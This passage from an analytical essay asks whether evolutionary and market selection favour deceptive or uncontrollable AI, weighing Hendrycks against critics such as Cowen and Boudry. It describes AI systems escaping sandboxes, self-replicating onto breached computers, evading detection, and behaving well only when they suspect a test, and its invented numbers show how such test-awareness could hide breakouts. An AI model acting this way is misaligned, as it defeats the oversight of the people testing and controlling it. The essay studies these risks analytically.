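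Suppose 10% of agents are lax, and each lax agent leaves 1.2 copies while each strict agent leaves one. Then W is 0.1 × 1.2 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.02. The average of w × z is 0.12, so the covariance is 0.12 − 1.02 × 0.1 = 0.018. If the copies are perfect, the second term is zero, and ΔZ is 0.018 ÷ 1.02, or about 0.0176. The lax share rises from 10% to 11.8% in one round and to about 81% after 20 rounds.

If inspectors find and withdraw a quarter of the lax agents' copies in every round, a lax agent leaves 1.2 × 0.75 = 0.9 copies, fewer than a strict agent does. The covariance becomes −0.009, and the share of lax agents falls.

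| Lax copies withdrawn each round | Lax share after 1 round | Lax share after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.8% | 81% |
| 10% | 10.7% | 34% |
| 16.7% | 10% | 10% |
| 25% | 9.1% | 1.3% |

The break-even rate is one in six, or 16.7%, because 1.2 × 5/6 = 1. It rises with the advantage of being lax. If lax agents spread 1.5 times as fast as strict ones, inspectors would have to withdraw a third of them, and if they spread 1.02 times as fast, withdrawing about 2% would be enough. If lax agents learned to recognise inspections, and the share caught dropped from 25% to 10%, below the 16.7% needed to break even, a population that had been getting safer would start getting more dangerous.

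The second term matters if developers repair the agents instead of withdrawing them. Suppose they retrain a quarter of the lax agents' copies to be strict. Lax agents still leave 1.2 copies each, so the covariance is still 0.018. But the average trait among those copies is now 0.75, so Δz is −0.25 for lax agents. The second term is therefore 0.1 × 1.2 × (−0.25) = −0.03. The two terms add up to −0.012, so the lax share falls to 8.8% even though selection favours lax agents.

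The equation is equally true in all these cases, so it can't show that lax agents win. Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield dismissed it as a tautology, and quoted a comparison with the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice to always score one more goal than the opponent. Frank replies that he had called it a mathematical tautology himself, meaning an exact restatement that can reveal relations people would otherwise miss. He agrees that the equation alone doesn't contain enough information to follow a population through many rounds. The 20-round figures above also assume that the advantage and the rate of withdrawal stay constant.

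Which agents win depends on the selection environment, which in this example includes the inspectors. In the 2025 textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, Hendrycks grants that the equation doesn't explain why a trait leads to more offspring. Hendrycks's case therefore rests on the claims about options, deception and competition, which the mathematics doesn't support.

### Why kindness might not evolve

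Natural selection has also produced vampire bats that feed hungry neighbours and ants that spend their lives working for a queen. Hendrycks reviews biologists' explanations for such behaviour and argues that none of the mechanisms they describe would protect people from advanced AI.

Reciprocity, the exchange of favours, works only while both sides have something to offer. An AI might need only seconds to return a favour that would take a person hours, so it would do better to trade with other AIs. Reputation can extend reciprocity to strangers, and the textbook gives the condition q > c/b, where c is what the giver loses by doing a favour, b is what the receiver gains, and q is the probability that an agent knows another's reputation. If the giver loses 1 and the receiver gains 4, agents need to know each other's reputations more than a quarter of the time. But as people's favours become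 worth less to an AI, b shrinks, and once b is smaller than c, no probability is high enough.

Kin selection favours helping a relative when r × b > c, where r is the relatedness between the two, b is the benefit to the relative and c is the loss to the helper. (Hendrycks's 2023 paper reverses this inequality, but the textbook states it correctly.) For siblings with r of one half, the benefit must be more than twice the loss. Hendrycks puts the relatedness between AIs and people far below that between cows and people, and people eat cows despite being related to them. Copies of the same AI, however, would be almost perfectly related and might favour each other over everyone else. One could object that language models are a kind of relative because they get much of their information from human writing, but kin selection would then favour caring for people only if that care made the shared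 information spread.

Group selection favours groups whose members cooperate, but it can also make those groups vicious to outsiders, as chimpanzees are. Hendrycks also expects AI-only groups to outcompete groups of AIs and people once the people no longer contribute anything. Nor does he rely on AIs reasoning their way to morality, which would protect people only if moral truths existed and were good for people, and if AIs could discover them and acted on them.

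These arguments are reasonable for AIs that no longer need people, but they don't apply to systems that spread only when people pay for, run and copy them. Selection strongly favors today's systems being useful to humans, and Hendrycks needs to explain how that would change.

### Remedies

Hendrycks expects no single remedy to be reliable and wants to combine several so that each covers gaps in the others. The first is to give AI agents better objectives, which is hard because AI systems find loopholes. In a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets, one system kept circling to hit the same three targets, crashing into other boats and catching fire, and never finished the race. Hendrycks also worries about committing powerful systems to a single moral theory, and suggests a simulated "moral parliament". Each theory would get seats in proportion to how probable people think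 it is, and the delegates would bargain and vote.

Since an agent can behave well just to pass a test, Hendrycks also wants safety measures inside the system. Researchers could inspect its workings for deception, or add an artificial conscience, a separate module that blocks immoral actions. Making the system report its beliefs honestly would also help, but it might deceive itself and then sincerely report something false. As an example of self-deception in people, Hendrycks cites a survey in which 94% of academics placed themselves in the top half of their field.

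Even a well-designed agent may not achieve its goal once it has to work with others, a problem Hendrycks calls goal subordination. In 2010, for example, one US government agency urged Americans to eat more cheese while another told them to eat less saturated fat. An AI that delegates work to other AIs could find its aims distorted in the same way, and agents that all want the same thing can still produce an outcome none of them wants. Hendrycks therefore proposes an "AI Leviathan", named after Thomas Hobbes's word for the state, in which many AIs, with human help, would band together against any AI that tried to dominate the rest. This would fail if one AI were stronger than all the others combined, and it would be disastrous if the AIs joined forces against people.

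Hendrycks discusses regulation last, using aviation as his model. US regulators must approve new aircraft before they enter service, and deaths in US commercial aviation fell by 95% in two decades. This example fits badly with the pessimism of the rest of the paper. Aircraft designs vary, manufacturers copy what works, and some designs sell better than others, so Lewontin's conditions hold, yet flying became much safer. Regulation didn't remove competitive pressure altogether, though. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes how Boeing, hurrying to match Airbus, tested a new control system inadequately, and two crashes killed 346 people.

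Hendrycks concedes that "unprecedented global and economic coordination" could prevent competitive struggles and thwart natural selection. In the paper's conclusion, he asks companies and states to coordinate in this way to "extinguish competitive pressures". He also advises against giving AIs rights for the next several decades, since people might then be unable to influence which ones spread. So even his version of the argument depends on what people do. Less coordination may also be enough. In the numerical example, competition continues, but the strict agents win because inspectors withdraw a quarter of the lax ones.

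### Cowen's request for a model

In April 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen replied to Hendrycks in a Marginal Revolution post, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*. Cowen asked why a paper with such an extreme conclusion contained no formal model, when evolutionary biology and economics have so many, and he asked for two assumptions in particular.

Cowen argues first that people will copy and recommend the AIs that please them, at least in the early days, as they already preferred GPT-4 to its predecessor. Few people look for ruthlessness when they hire an assistant, and Cowen doubts they would look for it in an AI. His second argument is that people can use principal-agent contracts, which reward an agent for results its employer wants. If AIs care only about their average reward, such contracts might work perfectly. If they dislike risk, they will do less than they should but still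 a fair amount. If they do nothing useful, people will stop investing in them, and selection would then work in humans' favor. Cowen also complains that Hendrycks's evidence on incentives relies on odd anecdotes, such as the story that a bounty on cobras in colonial Delhi led people to breed them, which Cowen thinks is probably false.

Cowen is right that the model should include users' tastes, but adding them doesn't settle the matter. Hendrycks's list of traits that might help an AI spread includes both being useful to its user and merely appearing useful. A system that flatters its users could please them more than an honest one. Contracts have the same weakness, because an employer can reward only the results it can see. Both of Cowen's assumptions favour well-behaved AIs to the extent that people can recognise bad behaviour, which the worked example represents as the rate of withdrawal.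 Cowen also limits both assumptions to an early period, while Hendrycks is mainly worried about what comes after it.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept in their overview that people would at first select cooperative AIs, but they expect this to end when AIs run most processes and deal mainly with each other. Even before then, they argue, humans have only "nominal influence" over selection, because companies have to choose the most competitive systems. As evidence they cite OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit and adopted a capped-profit structure in 2019 to raise money, and Anthropic, whose safety-minded founders later decided they had to sell products. Critics such as Maarten Boudry, in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), answer that people still breed AIs much as they breed domestic animals. Hendrycks also presented the natural-selection argument in TIME, in *The Darwinian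 Argument for Worrying About AI* (2023).

The two companies are poor examples of selection, since neither died out and both changed their own behaviour in response to incentives. Such changes belong in the second term of the Price equation, as do the changes developers make by retraining agents. Hendrycks comes close to saying this in the textbook, noting that researchers act on their projections of what would happen if they fell behind and that no real selection event has taken place. A credible rule or promise can quickly change those projections.

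Others have since begun to build the models that Cowen wanted. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), which takes up Hendrycks's concern, models AI programs that design their own successors. The programs determine which successors are possible, but people decide which ones get computing power, at least at first. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) identifies gradient descent as the most salient selection pressure on today's most powerful systems. This training procedure adjusts a model bit by bit to do better on a set objective. Developers choose that objective, though they may choose it badly.

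*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) comes closest to Cowen's first request. It models a "lineage" of AI copies that share one policy and must choose between two objectives. Users hand out the rewards, but the copies don't know in advance which objective will earn one. The lineage's growth and survival depend on how it divides its copies between the two. Selection favours the division with the fastest long-run growth, so the users' choice of what to reward influences which lineages survive.

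*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) finds that selection may take many human generations if the favoured type of AI starts out rare or has only a small advantage. For instance, a type that makes up 0.1% of a population and spreads 1% faster than the rest needs about 690 rounds to reach half. That is almost 350 years at two rounds a year, but less than 12 hours at one round a minute. Hendrycks's prediction of rapid change thus depends on AIs copying and altering themselves far faster than companies now release models. The delay could also give people false confidence, because in the paper's model, AIs that have just escaped human control over their copying don't change at once, and their early good behaviour may differ considerably from what selection eventually sustains.

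## Are AI systems bred by people or selected without them?

Breeders have made many kinds of dog meek and obedient through natural selection in Lewontin's minimal sense. Puppies differ, they take after their parents, and those that attack people leave fewer offspring because their owners kill them or stop them mating. In 2025 the philosophers Boudry and Friederich used this example against Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?*. Breeding meets all three of Lewontin's conditions and can still produce obedient dogs, so meeting those conditions can't show that AI will turn selfish.

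In an appendix, Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection as having little theoretical importance. Boudry and Friederich agree that the difference doesn't affect whether selection is happening, but they argue that it greatly affects which traits result. They accuse Hendrycks of using a definition of selection that includes breeders and then predicting what selection does without them. They also think little is gained by calling a bred trait selfish. For example, people's liking for floppy ears already explains why cocker spaniels have them, without saying that the dogs' genes manipulate breeders.

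Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this test, since most of them choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich apply the same test to AI. Selection is domesticated if people control what gets copied and by which criteria, and feral if systems copy themselves outside human control. Today's commercial models are clearly domesticated, since GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild.

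Domesticated AI systems can still be dangerous. An army that keeps the deadliest of its AI weapons and discards the rest is breeding them, just as some people breed dogs to fight. Given the objection, selfish instincts don't follow from Lewontin's conditions, but competition could still make the breeders want dangerous traits.

### Darwinian spaces

Boudry and Friederich take their framework from Godfrey-Smith, whose stricter version of the conditions Hendrycks also cites. Godfrey-Smith treats "Darwinian" as a matter of degree. He places populations in a "Darwinian space" made up of several scales, such as how faithfully their members copy themselves and how far their members' success depends on their own traits. Wild animals are paradigm cases, near one corner of the space. Marginal cases include empires, which grow at different rates without clearly reproducing, and most computer viruses,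 which reproduce without varying.

Three of the scales matter most for AI. The last column of the table is necessarily a guess.

| | Wild animals | Pedigree dogs | Commercial AI models | AIs copying themselves unsupervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What decides which variants spread** | Survival and mating | Breeders | Developers, customers, regulators | Access to computers, avoiding deletion |
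| **Where new variants come from** | Mutation and recombination | Mutation and recombination | Mostly design and training | Copying errors or the AIs' own changes |
| **Copying between lineages** | Rare | Through crossbreeding | Common | Possible |

New variants of animals come from small accidents. After repair, complex cells copy DNA with at most about one error per ten billion letters in each generation. Software can copy itself almost perfectly, so a new AI model usually differs from the last because engineers changed it, often in large jumps and with some idea of what the change would do. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) separates three processes that people often group together as AI evolution. In the Darwinian process, selection acts on variants that already exist. In the Lamarckian process, later models inherit improvements that earlier ones learned. In the third, which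 the paper calls agent-directed, AI agents decide where to search for improvements.

Copying between lineages is rare in animals. Bats can never borrow the wings that birds evolved, as the engineer Drexler (2025) puts it in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, but one AI team can adopt another's invention as soon as it reads the paper. This weakens selection between companies. Suppose a careless laboratory discovers a much cheaper way to train models. If nobody could copy the method, carelessness might spread along with it, but because rivals can, a careful laboratory can adopt the method without the carelessness. Still, copying does more to speed up change than to make it safe, because it can also spread a bad idea to every company within months.

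Boudry and Friederich give most weight to whether selection is blind or directed. Even if variation were random, a selector with foresight could keep the docile variants and discard the rest. Drexler reaches a similar view by asking what selection acts on in AI development. A wild animal that fails to preserve itself leaves no offspring, so self-preservation underlies all its other abilities. Engineers select parameters (the numbers inside a model) and training methods for improving task performance, which does not directly reward a model for continuing to exist. A product may even consist of dozens of models that start up for one job and then stop, leaving no obvious individual to preserve.

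Drexler limits this claim to what happens by default. Models trained on human writing learn how people pursue power and protect themselves, and can reproduce those patterns in some situations. Drexler also warns in a footnote about economic pressures on AI and corporate entities, a concern close to Hendrycks's.

### Aircraft and reactors

But breeders of AI compete, and a company may reluctantly breed something because its rivals will. Boudry and Friederich test this possibility on two older technologies.

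Hendrycks used aviation to show what regulation can achieve. Boudry and Friederich add that airlines compete on safety because passengers care about it, and so publish their safety records and investigate accidents thoroughly. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988, the discovery of serious security failures led to costly settlements that contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. This is selection in the strict sense, since a company disappeared partly because it was careless. But an airline's failures are public and kill its own customers. An AI product that harmed only outsiders might keep its customers, like a fish farm that pollutes its neighbours' water.

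Safety standards for nuclear power rose for decades, although critics had predicted that competition to build cheap reactors quickly would erode them. Nuclear power now causes very few deaths per unit of energy, even counting its accidents and waste. Some analysts think the rules have become so strict that they hold the industry back. If so, the example is less reassuring than Boudry and Friederich suggest. Regulation made reactors safe, but it also made them less competitive, and the industry lost ground to coal and gas, which faced fewer constraints and whose air pollution kills far more people.

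Boudry and Friederich admit that AI differs from both technologies in two ways that could make it harder to regulate. It has a far wider range of uses, and its dangers are harder to list. A nuclear regulator can list specific failures, such as a loss of coolant, whereas AI could cause harm through bioweapons, concentrated political power, systems that seize resources, or something nobody has thought of. They answer that many uses will bring many kinds of testing, and so many selection pressures applied with some foresight. That is a fair reason to doubt that selfish instincts will evolve, but it doesn't make the unlisted dangers easier to regulate.

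Engineers also understand much less about how AI models work than about how reactors work. Boudry and Friederich point out that breeders worked for thousands of years without knowing what a gene was. They relied on trial and error, which sometimes went wrong, as when new potato varieties turned out to be poisonous. Breeders weren't selecting blindly just because they didn't understand genes, but they could select only on what they could observe. That limit became a central issue in the later debate.

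The philosophers Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about feral selection. They borrow a scenario from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, in which an army walls off a jungle where millions of robots fight for control of a factory, and the winners get to print their offspring. After many generations, Boudry and Friederich would expect this contest to produce machines that seek dominance and resist being switched off. They think someone might set up a contest like this deliberately, or let AI systems escape by accident.

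They add that escape needn't lead to blind selection. A superintelligent AI could plan its own development, and they ask why it would submit to anything as clumsy as natural selection. This argument works for a single AI with no rivals. But if several such AIs compete for the same computers, each may plan its future well and still have to match what the others do, just as directors of competing companies must despite their foresight.

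### Evolvable AI

Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry gave a more worried answer in *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026. Müller studies the evolution of viruses, Steels founded the AI laboratory at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, and Szathmáry co-wrote a standard work on the major transitions in evolution. These transitions changed the units on which selection acts. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts only seven or eight in nearly four billion years. *Evolvable AI* suggests that AI could bring another.

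They use "evolvable AI" to mean systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and control erodes. These correspond closely to domesticated and feral selection. They argue that selfish replication in ecosystem scenarios reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems.

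Their evidence includes Tierra, a program from the early 1990s in which small pieces of code copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Nobody gives the code a goal. Boudry recounts in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that parasites evolved in such systems, and then parasites of the parasites, so cheating can evolve without intelligence or any intention to cheat. Tierra is weaker evidence that digital evolution would go on to produce something formidable. Hu and Rong (2025) note in *Spore in the Wild* that Tierra and a similar system, Avida, typically levelled off after an early burst of novelty. Some researchers think this happened because the systems were closed off from the outside world, which AI agents with internet access would not be.

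Müller and colleagues think some current methods are edging closer to an ecosystem. Their most striking example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that improves coding agents in a loop:

1. The system picks an agent from an archive of earlier ones.
2. A language model writes a modified version.
3. The system tests the new version on coding problems.
4. It adds viable versions to the archive, where they can become parents in turn.

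Because the agents are programs that write code, the process can also make them better at improving themselves. Boudry replies that people chose the coding problems and so still decide which agents reproduce, which makes the machine a breeding programme. He seems right, but a coding test selects only for what it measures. A change that made an agent better at fixing bugs but worse at respecting limits would pass unless somebody also tested whether it respected them.

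### Why imperfect containment selects for evasion

Boudry accepts another of the trio's warnings, about trying to remove AIs that have already escaped. Any control that is less than fully effective favours whatever it fails to catch, just as antibiotics kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply.

In an example with invented numbers, a million escaped programs are easy to detect and one is hard to detect. Each round, every program copies itself once, and then defenders delete 99% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. The easy population is multiplied by 2 × 0.01 = 0.02 each round, and the hard one by 2 × 0.9 = 1.8. The numbers in the table are averages.

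| After round | Easy to detect | Hard to detect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| 1 | 20,000 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 400 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 8 | 5.8 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 10.5 |
| 24 | 0 | 1.3 million |

For three rounds the defenders appear to be winning easily. By round 24 they face more programs than they started with, and nearly all of these are the kind the defenders can't find.

Müller and colleagues say that control selects for evasion unless it is 100% efficient. That is true, but control can succeed without being perfect. If the defenders in the example caught 60% of the hard programs, each of those would leave 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 programs per round, and they would die out as well. Selection would still favour them over the easy ones until the last was gone. Control succeeds if even the best evader leaves fewer than one surviving program per round and no better evader appears before the programs die out.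 If each program became ten in each round, defenders would have to catch more than 90%.

Boudry expects a long arms race. He argues that computer viruses have fought antivirus software for decades without a catastrophe, that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and that docile AIs could help to hunt feral ones. Computer viruses are a weaker comparison than they seem, because most of them copy themselves without variation, as Boudry and Friederich note in a joint paper, and people write the new ones. The comparison with parasites is also doubtful, since a parasite that kills all its hosts dies with them, while an AI might need computers and electricity more than it needs people. The docile AIs are a better reason for hope, because when early humans hunted large animals to extinction, an example Boudry mentions, nothing of comparable intelligence was defending the animals.

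Escaped AIs might also behave well for a while. A commenter on Boudry's essay notes that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because they descend from animals that people bred. This fits the model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, in which good behaviour can outlast human control but isn't permanent.

### Who counts as a breeder?

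Müller and two colleagues criticised the domestication argument in their paper, and Boudry then published a short commentary in PNAS in July 2026. Müller and colleagues replied in the same journal, and Boudry answered on his blog.

They first object that Boudry and Friederich assume a central authority controls copying. Some developers publish their models' weights (the learned parameters), and anyone with suitable hardware can then copy and modify the model. Users, hobbyists and competitors help decide which versions spread, so the result "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry answers that husbandry was always decentralized. Thousands of farmers and dog owners, most with no plan, produced medieval crops and the older dog breeds. Boudry also thinks that having many selectors who want different things makes it less likely that one selfish type of AI will emerge everywhere.

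This dispute is partly about the definition of domesticated selection, which requires control over both copying and the selection criteria. Each person who copies an open model controls that copy, but nobody controls the criteria for the whole population. Boudry's point about diversity holds on average, but feral selection could start from a single unusual case. Suppose 10,000 people modify an open model, and each has an independent one in 10,000 chance of releasing a version that copies itself without permission. The chance that at least one of them does so is about 63%, however harmless the other versions are.

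The trio also argue that selection continues after a company releases a model. The developer may breed for docility, but platforms may favour versions that hold people's attention, criminals may favour versions that are good at attacking, and markets may reward an early release over a safe one. Boudry accepts all this but denies that it is blind selection. Tobacco companies, for example, designed cigarettes to be addictive, so that harm came from human intentions.

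This is a good answer to the claim that AI will evolve drives of its own, but it concedes almost all of the broader argument about competition, because a tobacco company that made its cigarettes less addictive would probably have lost customers to one that didn't. Drexler, who shares Boudry's view of AI drives, thinks the main danger is that AI systems are selected to please people. Social media algorithms did what their makers selected them to do, and in Drexler's account they still produced addiction and polarisation. Both writers therefore see the danger in the market in which people breed AI rather than in the nature of AI.

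### Can breeders trust what they see?

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that breeding can go wrong even under human control, because people will inevitably judge complex AI systems by their "phenotype" (outward behaviour). Behavioural tests can easily miss a rare but catastrophic failure. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry agrees that this carries some risk, but repeats that dog breeders also selected on behaviour without understanding what produced it.

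Boudry and Friederich expect developers to build AIs with "situational awareness", an understanding of what they are and how people train and test them. Unlike a dog, such an AI could know which traits its breeders want and pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich argue that it would do so only if it were already selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. A Darwinian explanation would also require each generation to become slightly more selfish without the designers noticing and selecting against it.

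The charge of circularity is fair against anyone who says that selection created the selfish motive. But selection can favour concealment without any motive. Barnyard grass growing among rice has come to resemble rice seedlings, because farmers who weed by hand pull up the plants they can tell apart. This happened even though the farmers were selecting intelligently, with a clear aim, and the grass had no motive to deceive them. Likewise, if developers remove bad behaviour only where they can see it, the bad behaviour they don't see will remain.

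Boudry's two later essays are in tension. In the first, he argues that deception works against an AI because companies respond by retraining the model and selecting against the behaviour in later releases. In the second, he argues that once a model is deployed, its future propagation does not depend on how well it deceives anyone. But if companies retrain the models they catch deceiving people, a deceptive pattern survives into the next release partly by going unnoticed. Boudry may still be right that today's models have no self-interest and only imitate deceivers in human writing, but companies would still face the practical problem of deception they fail to detect.

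### Does intelligence loosen control?

Farmers breed animals for traits such as the taste of their milk, which don't affect whether the farmer stays in charge. AI developers breed for cognitive ability, and Müller and colleagues think this closes "the very gap that enables human control". In their reply, they add that there is a trade-off between usefulness and controllability.

Boudry offers chess as a counterexample. Chess programs have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control, and he thinks a desire for dominance has to come from programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. The example shows that ability in one field can increase without producing a will to power. But Boudry and Friederich also use chess programs to illustrate systems that have no idea what they are or how they affect the world, and they expect advanced AI to be different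 in that respect. The gap argument also doesn't require a desire for dominance, because a supervisor who can't follow an AI's work will miss its ordinary mistakes too.

Müller and colleagues argue that the danger is close, citing laboratory results in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, in some cases onto computers they had broken into. They say that these abilities did not come from evolution, but think they could make an uncontrolled ecosystem possible. Commenters on Boudry's second essay mention an incident in which an agent running on OpenAI models left its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. These cases count against the idea that people always decide where an AI runs. They don't yet amount to feral selection, which would also require copies that differ, pass on their differences and keep spreading.

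Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, turn this distinction into a checklist. Regulators would ask whether an AI system can:

- start new copies of itself;
- pass on its memories, tools or code;
- produce variations by rewriting or retraining itself;
- come under selection, for instance through rewards, engagement or sales;
- act on the outside world, for instance through a browser or cloud computers.

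This is more useful than asking whether AI in general is tame or feral. A commercial agent that keeps notes between jobs, browses the web and competes for customers already has parts of the last four properties, or of at least three if it never alters itself. Rana and Singh, whose central question is "Can this system become a lineage?", would forbid such an agent from acquiring cloud computing on its own or deploying itself unsupervised, and would require developers to record every variant's ancestry.

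Both sides of the PNAS exchange want to ban the release of self-replicating agents, but they disagree about how much further to go. According to a press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the trio want "absolute and complete" centralised human control over AI reproduction. In their reply, they invoke the precautionary principle and argue that where the collapse of society is possible, policy should address the worst case within the range of expert opinion.

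Boudry thinks that rule accounts for the risks of acting but not the risks of holding back. His examples include the resistance to nuclear power, which prolonged the burning of fossil fuels, and the suspension of AstraZeneca's COVID vaccine over blood clots, which COVID caused far more often. But he takes seriously a narrower rule for catastrophic and irreversible harms, which would probably cover uncontrolled replication. Absolute control over every copy is harder to defend, if only because people already have copies of open models that nobody can take back.

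### Breeding Claude

Recent tests of Anthropic's models give some support to each side. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 was less likely in controlled tests to leave its sandbox, the sealed-off environment where it is supposed to work. Anthropic also says that the model has become better at finding software vulnerabilities.

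As Boudry's argument predicts, the developer tested for a trait it didn't want, and a later version showed less of it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) also reports improvements in coding and reasoning, faster output and a lower price than for version 5.1. In this case, at least, competition didn't force a company to choose between making its product more useful and making it easier to control.

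Before this improvement, in September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 had raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic said it had become less certain after incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests.

The sandbox results are reassuring only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. An AI with the situational awareness that Boudry and Friederich expect could recognise a test and behave well until it ended.

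To see how large this effect could be, imagine a model that breaks out of its sandbox half the time when it believes a situation is real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspected a test in 95% of trials, testers would see it break out in 0.5 × 5% = 2.5% of them. A much tamer model that broke out 2.5% of the time everywhere would get the same score. (These numbers are invented.)

Testers could look separately at the trials in which the model voiced no suspicion of being tested. In 1,000 trials of the first model, there would be about 50 of these, with breakouts in roughly 25. Any 50 trials of the tamer model would produce about one breakout. Testers could therefore tell the two models apart, provided that a model that doesn't mention being tested really doesn't suspect it. They would have much more trouble telling a breakout rate of 2.5% from zero, and they would almost certainly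 miss a rate of one in a thousand.

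## Do markets eliminate firms that restrain themselves?

A company can train its AI models carefully only while it stays in business. Since 1950 economists have argued about whether markets eliminate firms that don't maximise profit. A company that gives up profit for safety or honesty is such a firm, so the answers apply to it too.

### A mild test and a strict one

The standard textbook assumption at the time was that every firm chooses whatever brings the most profit. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, objected that nobody can follow this rule when the future is uncertain. Each choice has a range of possible profits, and if one choice has a higher average while another has less risk, it makes no sense to ask which one maximizes profit.

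Alchian thought economists didn't need the assumption. Suppose thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they pick at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Soon the only travellers still moving are on that road, and an onlooker might think they had planned ahead. If the petrol then moves to another road, some of the travellers stranded there can set off again, and the pattern of traffic changes although nobody has changed route. In the same way, an economist who knows what a market rewards can predict which firms will do well, even if the firms themselves don't know it.

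In this account, a firm survives if it makes a profit, even if it could have made a larger one. It needs to do well only against its "actual competitors", just as the fastest runner wins a race even if all the runners are loafing. A firm can therefore spend money on safety and survive, provided it still makes a profit and its rivals aren't good enough to take its customers.

In 1953 Milton Friedman drew a stronger conclusion, that economists can treat firms as if they were maximising profit. He argued that a firm gains resources and expands when its behaviour happens to fit profit maximisation, and loses resources when it doesn't, whatever determines that behaviour, even habit or chance. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) quotes a version of this argument from Stephen Enke, who limited it to the long run and to firms in active competition. On this view, competition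 eventually removes every firm whose restraint reduces its profit, even slightly.

Alchian also warned against inferring too much from survival. He used an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair plays until the winner of the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and a visitor might mistake the players in the lead for experts. Likewise, a firm's long survival doesn't prove that its policies were good unless one knows how many firms started.

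### What selection requires

Sidney Winter tested Friedman's claim in a dissertation, *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964). Looking back on it, Winter (2016), in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, writes that his models made the conclusion depend on several assumptions that Friedman hadn't mentioned. Tokumaru, in *Innovation and Organization*, sets out the main ones:

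- **Stable rules.** Selection takes time, so firms must keep behaving in the same way for long enough to gain or suffer from it. The economist Edith Penrose had made a similar criticism of Alchian in 1952, pointing out that random behaviour gives selection nothing to work on.
- **Growth tied to profit.** Profitable firms must expand and unprofitable ones must shrink.
- **Enough time.** Conditions must stay the same until the weaker firms have gone.
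- **Limited entry.** If enough new firms of a weak type keep arriving, that type can remain common even though its members do badly.

Winter also distinguished a firm's rules from the actions it takes under them. Two firms may charge the same price, one after careful calculation and the other out of habit. They earn the same until conditions change and the habit starts losing money. Safety commitments can work the same way. A promise never to release a model above a certain level of danger costs a company nothing while all its models are below that level. Its survival during that time is no evidence that it could survive keeping the promise once it can build more dangerous models.

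In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, Nelson and Winter (1982) started from the stability of firms. They argued that large firms mostly follow routines, such as setting prices by adding a fixed percentage to costs, and that these routines work roughly like genes. In one of their models, which holds prices fixed, firms that maximise profit have the most earnings to reinvest and come to dominate. But when Blume and Easley let prices respond to the growth of firms, they found that inefficient firms could sometimes drive out efficient ones, because a firm's growth can change the prices that made it profitable.

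Penrose made the related objection that firms try to change the conditions they face. A developer does this when it lobbies for compulsory safety tests. If it succeeds, its rivals also have to pay a cost it was already paying.

Maximising profit can shorten a firm's life. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, model an owner who maximises the expected value of present and future dividends. Such an owner builds up the firm's capital to a certain level and pays out everything above it, because beyond that level a dollar kept in the firm is worth less to the owner than a dollar paid out. The capital stops growing, so a long enough run of losses will eventually use it up. A firm whose owner takes out less money has some chance of never going bankrupt. If new firms are varied enough, practically all long-run survivors will be firms that didn't maximise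 profit.

"Eventually" may be a long time, though. A firm that has a one in four chance of a loss each year, and goes bankrupt only after three bad years in a row, would last 84 years on average. The caution that helps firms survive in Dutta and Radner's model is also caution with money, a kind of slack, and a firm can be careful with its cash while selling dangerous products. Their proof still rules out the general claim that competition leaves only profit maximisers.

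### How strong is selection in practice?

Firms within an industry differ widely in efficiency, which suggests that markets do not remove weak firms quickly. A 2011 review by the economist Chad Syverson reports that in narrowly defined US manufacturing industries, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes on average 1.92 times as much as one at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. *The Sources and Consequences of Productivity Differences* (Syverson, 2012) gives saw blades as an example of such an industry. At the average ratio, the weaker plant would need 92% more inputs to make the same number of blades. Such differences persist over time.

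Restraint that only raises a firm's costs has the same effect on profits as inefficiency. In an industry where plants can stay open while using nearly twice the inputs of others for the same output, a safety rule that adds 5% to costs probably won't close a firm. The comparison calls for caution, because some of the measured gap may be error, and a weak plant may survive because it pays low wages or because its customers have no other supplier nearby.

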